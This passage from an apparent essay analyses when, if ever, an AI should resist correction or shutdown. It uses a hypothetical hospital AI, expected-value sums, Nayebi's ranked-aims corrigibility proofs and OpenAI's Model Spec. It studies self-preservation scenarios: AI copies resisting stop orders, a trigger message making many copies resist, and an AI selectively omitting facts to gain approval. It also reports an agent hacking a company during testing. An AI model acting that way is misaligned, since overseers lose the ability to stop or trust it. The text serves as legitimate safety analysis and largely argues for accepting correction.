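The totals also apply to a copy that has judged its situation to be exceptional. Only 10 of the 10,010 copies that reach this judgment are right, so the chance that resisting is warranted is about 1 in 1,000. That is far above the threshold, and the copy should count it. But if the copy estimates the chance at 50 percent from its own reasoning, it has left out how often such reasoning is wrong. For this copy, the expected value of resisting is about +950 units if a mistake does 50 units of harm and about −4,000 if it does 5,000.

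Judging each decision separately could also leave a designer with no reason to reduce the mistakes. Barrington describes a clinician who may ignore risks below 1 in 500,000. A dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a chemical that turns the vaccine bright pink raises that chance to 1 in 1 million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician is indifferent between the two doses. Over 10 billion patients, the pink vaccine would kill about 10,000 people and the original about 100.

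With the same improvement, the rule for resisting would lead to only 100 mistakes, because the AI would be mistaken in 1 of every 100 million orders instead of 1 in a million. Even if each mistake lost 5,000 units, the total loss would be 500,000, and the rule would be worth +9,500,000. A designer who rounded both error rates down to zero would see no point in the extra work.

### Estimating the rates and costs

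The rate of mistakes is the easiest of these figures to test. At a loss of 5,000 units per mistake, the rule does more good than harm only if the copies make fewer than 2,000 mistakes in 10 billion orders, or 1 in 5 million. To be 95 percent confident of a rate that low, a developer would need about 15 million independent tests without a mistake. The tests would also have to resemble the orders the copies will receive, including the confusing ones.

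The rate of warranted cases is much harder to estimate. If it is 1 in a billion, a developer would have to examine about 3 billion real orders to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If it is 1 in 100 billion, the expected gain over the whole deployment falls from 10,000,000 units to 100,000, and the rule fails even with mistakes at 50 units each. A developer who had watched a few million orders could not tell these two rates apart.

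The average loss from a mistake can depend on very rare disasters. Suppose 9,999 of the mistakes only delay a repair, for a loss of 50 units each, but in the remaining case the transfer wipes the records of every hospital on the network, for a loss of 100,000,000 units. The average loss is then about 10,050 units. A developer who had seen the first few hundred mistakes would probably have estimated the average at 50 and adopted a rule that loses about 90 million units.

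The harm may also rise with the number of mistakes. One AI that wrongly refuses to stop is a nuisance to one engineer. After thousands of refusals, engineers everywhere would have to assume an order to stop might fail, and would need another way to shut the system down.

Finally, the mistakes may not be independent. Copies of a model share its flaws, so a change in the wording of a routine order could make thousands of them resist on the same day. Someone who discovered a message that triggers the rule could also send it to every copy. If 1 order in 10,000 came with such a message, the copies would make a million mistakes. Even if each mistake lost only 50 units, the total loss would be 50,000,000 units, five times what the rule gains from the ten cases in which resisting is right.

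## Ranking acceptance of correction above other aims

If a designer doubts that any rule for when to resist correction would be accurate enough, they could decide that the AI should never resist. The AI would rank accepting correction above all its other aims, so no gain on those aims, however large or likely, could justify disobeying an order to stop. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

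Smith models such a ranking by giving each outcome several utilities in order of importance. For the hospital AI, the first could be −1 if it resists and 0 if it accepts, and the second could cover everything else. On the original list of 200 hypotheses, resisting is worth (−1, +150) and accepting is worth (0, 0). The AI compares the first numbers and accepts because 0 is higher than −1, and it would still accept if the +150 were +150 trillion.

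An infinite penalty for resisting would hide differences in probability, as the infinite prize does in Duncan's lotteries, though it might seem simpler. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but have a 20 percent, 1 percent and 1 in 100 million chance, respectively, of killing the patient. If a death has infinite disutility, the doctor may pick any of them. With a list of utilities, the drugs' first numbers are −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, and the doctor has to choose the safest drug.

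### Nayebi's five ranked aims

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses a similar ranking to design a corrigible AI, one that stays open to correction. It should shut down when asked, and should neither prevent people from pressing its off switch nor press the switch itself. Any successors it builds should do the same. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

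The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything, the AI can send messages, and acting at once disables the switch. The AI has five aims, in this order:

1. Deference scores +1 if the AI waits for the human's decision and −1 if it acts at once or shuts itself off.
2. Switch access loses points for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness scores +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
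4. Low impact loses points when the AI's behavior changes how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. Task performance scores between −B and +B, where B is a fixed limit.

The AI multiplies each score by a weight, from α₁ for deference down to α₅ for the task, and maximizes the total. The weights have to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > 2Bα₅ ÷ |c|,

where |c| is the size of the smallest low-impact penalty the AI can incur.

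Nayebi proves that in a single round, an AI with these weights always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. The proof considers an AI that sometimes acts without waiting, and changes its policy so that it waits instead. Its deference score rises from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α₁. At worst, it loses 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on truthfulness, impact and the task. The first condition ensures that this loss is smaller than the gain, so acting without waiting is never the best policy.

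For the hospital AI, suppose B is 1,000,000 units, |c| is 1 and the task has a weight of 1. Weights of 4.3, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 million for the other four aims would satisfy the conditions. Waiting then gains 8.6 million units on deference alone, so a pool of hypotheses worth 150 units makes no difference.

This ranking isn't strictly lexical, because the AI adds up finite numbers and the order holds only if the task score has a limit. Without a limit, a mugger could offer more than 43 billion units, and a 1 in 5,000 chance of gaining them would outweigh the 8.6 million.

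Nayebi also allows for errors in what the AI has learned. If the AI plans perfectly but its total score is off by up to ε units, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most

4ε × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The Δs are the margins by which the weights satisfy the three conditions, in units of total score. In the example they are 100,000, 300,000 and 100,000. With these margins, an error of 1,000 units allows a failure rate of up to about 9 percent. The error would have to be below about 0.002 units to guarantee fewer than 1 failure in 5 million, which was the break-even rate for the earlier rule for resisting when mistakes were harmful. The true failure rate could be far below the guaranteed limit. Larger weights would widen the margins, but they would also magnify errors in the scores they multiply.

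The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Larger weights alone are enough only if the AI discounts the future so steeply that later gains can't outweigh deference now. When |c| is 1, each round must count less than a third as much as the one before. A more patient AI also needs a limit on its rewards. At a discount factor of 0.3, the formula for ten rounds multiplies the possible failure rate by about 73,000, because it adds the chances of failure in every round and errors in later rounds matter more.

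Deference does not guarantee a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, but the human approves every action, so a perfectly corrigible AI produces −2 every time. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the human stops the AI whenever stopping looks better, and that stopping does no harm on average.

The hypotheses that favor resisting can still affect what the AI says. The AI chooses the message most likely to lead to a good result for the task, within the limits on lying and impact. The hospital AI could therefore warn the engineer about the drug doses before stopping. But as Nayebi notes, a true message can leave out crucial information, and an AI that wanted approval might mention only the reasons to continue.

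### Developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision of October 29, 2026 added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that models must support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and that they should report evidence that their oversight has been compromised and any disagreement with a decision. A model should therefore at least report a suspicion that a password has been stolen.

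Root-level instructions, which come only from the Spec, rank above those of developers and users. Within those limits, the model has to work out what people want, and Infobae notes that OpenAI doesn't mean literal obedience. But the model may not treat its prediction of what someone would decide on reflection as if that person had already decided it. So the hospital AI may not justify overriding the engineer by concluding that she would want the transfer finished if she knew what it knew.

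Another root-level rule is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The model then doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to be in a test. OpenAI had reason to care about this, since an autonomous agent hacked the company Hugging Face during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. However, OpenAI moved the broader principle of controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can override it.

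Thezvi contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model that relies on character may handle unforeseen cases better than one that relies on rules, but it may also be easier to talk into an exception. Written rules don't guarantee a model's behavior either. CNA reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

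### Small chances of interference

Ranking correction first works well when an engineer gives an order and the AI either obeys or doesn't, but less well in other situations, where almost anything the AI does has some chance of accidentally interfering with oversight.

Suppose compressing old log files is worth 10 units but has a one in a billion chance of destroying a record the engineer would need to notice a fault. If the first utility covers any loss of oversight, compressing the files is worth (−0.000000001, +10) and leaving them alone is worth (0, 0), so the AI must leave them alone. That may not be safe either, since a full disk could stop the monitoring software. The AI would then have to compare two tiny chances, and the 10 units would matter only if those chances were exactly equal.

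Smith finds the same problem in a moral rule that ranks lives above headaches. The rule would forbid driving to the pharmacy for painkillers, because the drive carries a small chance of a fatal accident. In Smith's view, ignoring that chance saves effort and also lets the value of relieving the headache affect the decision.

Exempting small chances of interference is the obvious remedy, but the AI must then either judge each action separately or pool them. If each compression had a 1 in 500,000 chance of destroying a record the engineer needed, it would be well below the hospital AI's threshold of 1 in 100,000. An AI that judged each compression separately and performed 1,000 a day would have a 52 percent chance of destroying at least one such record within a year. If it pooled them instead, it would reach the threshold after about five compressions, and no amount of ordinary benefit could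 then justify another.

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) suggests how to choose the exemption. An official who ranks pedestrians' safety above passengers' enjoyment is considering a higher speed limit for self-driving cars. Raising the limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units of safety, an expected loss of 1. Keeping it has a 45 percent chance of losing 2 units, an expected loss of 0.9, so she should keep it.

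Lee-Stronach would have her use a relative threshold, here 1/99 of the probability of the most likely possibility. Raising the limit then seems to carry no danger, so she raises it. The exemption was meant to give passengers' enjoyment some weight, but it also makes her choose the option with the greater expected harm to pedestrians.

Lee-Stronach doesn't propose this figure for every situation. The right threshold is the one that best serves the top-ranked aim when followed as a rule, given the stakes, the time available and the decision-maker's ability to weigh evidence. This justification makes sense for a busy official, but Lee-Stronach concedes that more capable agents might be able to handle extremely small probabilities. Such agents would lose this reason for ignoring those probabilities. An AI that got better at estimating them might find more and more ordinary tasks forbidden.

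### The two skiers

Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem of combined exemptions for rules against killing innocent people. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, either deliberately or by accident, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Someone who refuses to kill the innocent, but can never be certain who is innocent, might decide to shoot only if the chance that the skier is innocent is below a threshold.

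Suppose the threshold is 5 percent and there are two such skiers, each with an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting each skier when the two shootings are considered separately. But the probability that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 percent, so the rule forbids shooting both.

The hospital AI would be in this position if it had to install two updates, each with a 1 in 150,000 chance of disabling its off switch. Either update alone would pass the AI's threshold, but the two together would fail because their combined chance of disabling the switch is about 1 in 75,000.

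Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier has a right not to be shot if he is innocent, but the two together aren't a third person with rights, so their combined chance of innocence doesn't count against shooting both. This is plausible for skiers, but both updates threaten the same off switch, and the engineer who needs it to work has no reason to care which update disables it.

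Lee-Stronach thinks the conflict comes from describing the decision in two ways at once. The official can ask separately whether pedestrians will be careless on weekdays and on weekends, or ask whether they will be careless at any time. Each description gives a consistent answer, and her moral theory has to settle which description to use. If the danger falls on particular people, such as children who are out on weekends, she should consider the periods separately so that nobody bears an unfair share. If the danger is spread evenly, as with a nuclear disaster, only the total may matter.

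Losing the ability to stop an AI seems more like the nuclear disaster, so a designer who accepted Lee-Stronach's reply would have the AI combine its chances of interference. This removes the inconsistency but leaves the AI unable to do much work.

Smith would exempt outcomes for being abnormal rather than improbable, so two exempt updates remain exempt together. In the case of the skiers, if the 4 percent were only a statistic about skiers on that mountain, an innocent skier would need no special explanation, and the rule would exempt neither shot. But if the hospital's compression software had passed careful tests, the AI could ignore the chance of a lost record across a year's 365,000 compressions, even though at least one loss was more likely than not. The roof with 20 supports raised the same problem.

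### A limit on the value of ordinary work

Lee-Stronach also develops an approach that needs no threshold. Each additional headache cured is worth a little less than the one before, so the total approaches 10 units without reaching it, while saving a life is worth 10. Saving a life then outweighs curing any number of headaches, but curing enough headaches can outweigh a small chance of saving a life. If a charity's mosquito nets have a 1 percent chance of saving someone, a donation to it is worth 0.1 units, less than the roughly 5 units from curing thousands of headaches.

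A designer could also limit the value of the AI's ordinary work, much as Nayebi limits the task score. Suppose the work's total value is capped at 10 units and losing oversight counts as a loss of 10 million. The AI would never resist an order for the sake of its work, because even a guaranteed gain would be worth at most 10 units. It could still compress log files, since a one in a billion chance of losing oversight lowers the expected value by only 0.01 units. The largest acceptable risk, even for the most valuable work, is the ratio of the two figures, which here is 1 in a million.

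Lee-Stronach admits that this approach is particularly likely to give conflicting verdicts when choices are judged separately and when they are judged together. If a day's work is worth 5 units on its own and carries a 1 in 5 million chance that oversight will be lost, the expected loss is 2 units and the AI should do the work. A hundred such days have an expected loss of about 200 units, but their total value is still below 10, so the AI would approve each day's work and reject the hundred days together.

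This is easier to repair than the two-skiers problem, because small risks add up instead of being dropped. The AI would need to keep a running total of the work it has done and value each new task by how much it adds to that total. As the total approached the limit, the AI would accept smaller and smaller risks for more work. The designer would have to decide when to reset the total.

### Whether to allow exceptions

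The main objection to a fixed ranking is that the AI accepts correction even when its reasons to resist are sound. Suppose the 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster comes from reliable hospital records that the engineer hasn't seen. With no rivals on the list, continuing is worth 150 units more than stopping, but the AI stops every time. In the earlier example of 10 billion orders, an AI that always accepted would lose the 10,000,000 units at stake in the ten cases where resisting was right.

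The ranking also gives control to anyone who can issue an order. A designer might tell the AI to accept only genuine corrections, but then the AI has to decide which ones are genuine, and each of the 200 hypotheses could become a possible way for the order to be fake. A fixed test, such as a password and confirmation from a second engineer, would prevent this, but the AI would then obey any intruder who passed it.

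The best argument for the ranking is that an AI can't reliably check its own list of exceptions. On the original list, resisting is worth +150 units only if nothing is wrong with the reasoning that produced it. Suppose there is a probability q that the list comes from a fault in the AI and that resisting would then lose 1,000,000 units. The value of resisting falls to about

150 − 1,000,000 × q,

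which is negative once q is above 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700. An AI would need extraordinary evidence about itself to rule out a fault that unlikely. Potash found much larger inconsistencies than that even in the best models' probabilities.

An AI could include q in its calculation and keep netting as before, but a faulty AI might also estimate q badly, as Carey's AI with the reversed sign would. Under a fixed ranking, accepting correction doesn't depend on the AI's estimate of q.

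This suggests that the ranking shouldn't be a claim about what matters most. Lee-Stronach says a lexical priority can be understood to mean that the top-ranked consideration outweighs the others, cancels their value or excludes them from the decision. The idea of exclusion, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, seems to fit correction best. The patients' lives are worth as much as before, and the engineer may well be wrong, but the AI isn't the one who should act on that possibility. Lee-Stronach points out that it isn't obvious how an excluding reason works under uncertainty, for instance whether it weakens when the AI is only fairly sure that it applies.

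A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by ranking acts instead of probabilities. Once the AI has received an order to stop through an agreed channel, it can know without estimating anything that continuing would be resisting. The designer could apply the firm rule to that case and give a large but finite weight to the chance that ordinary work interferes with oversight by accident. The AI would still give up the 150 units when its reasons were sound, though it could recover some of them by telling the engineer about the records before it stopped.
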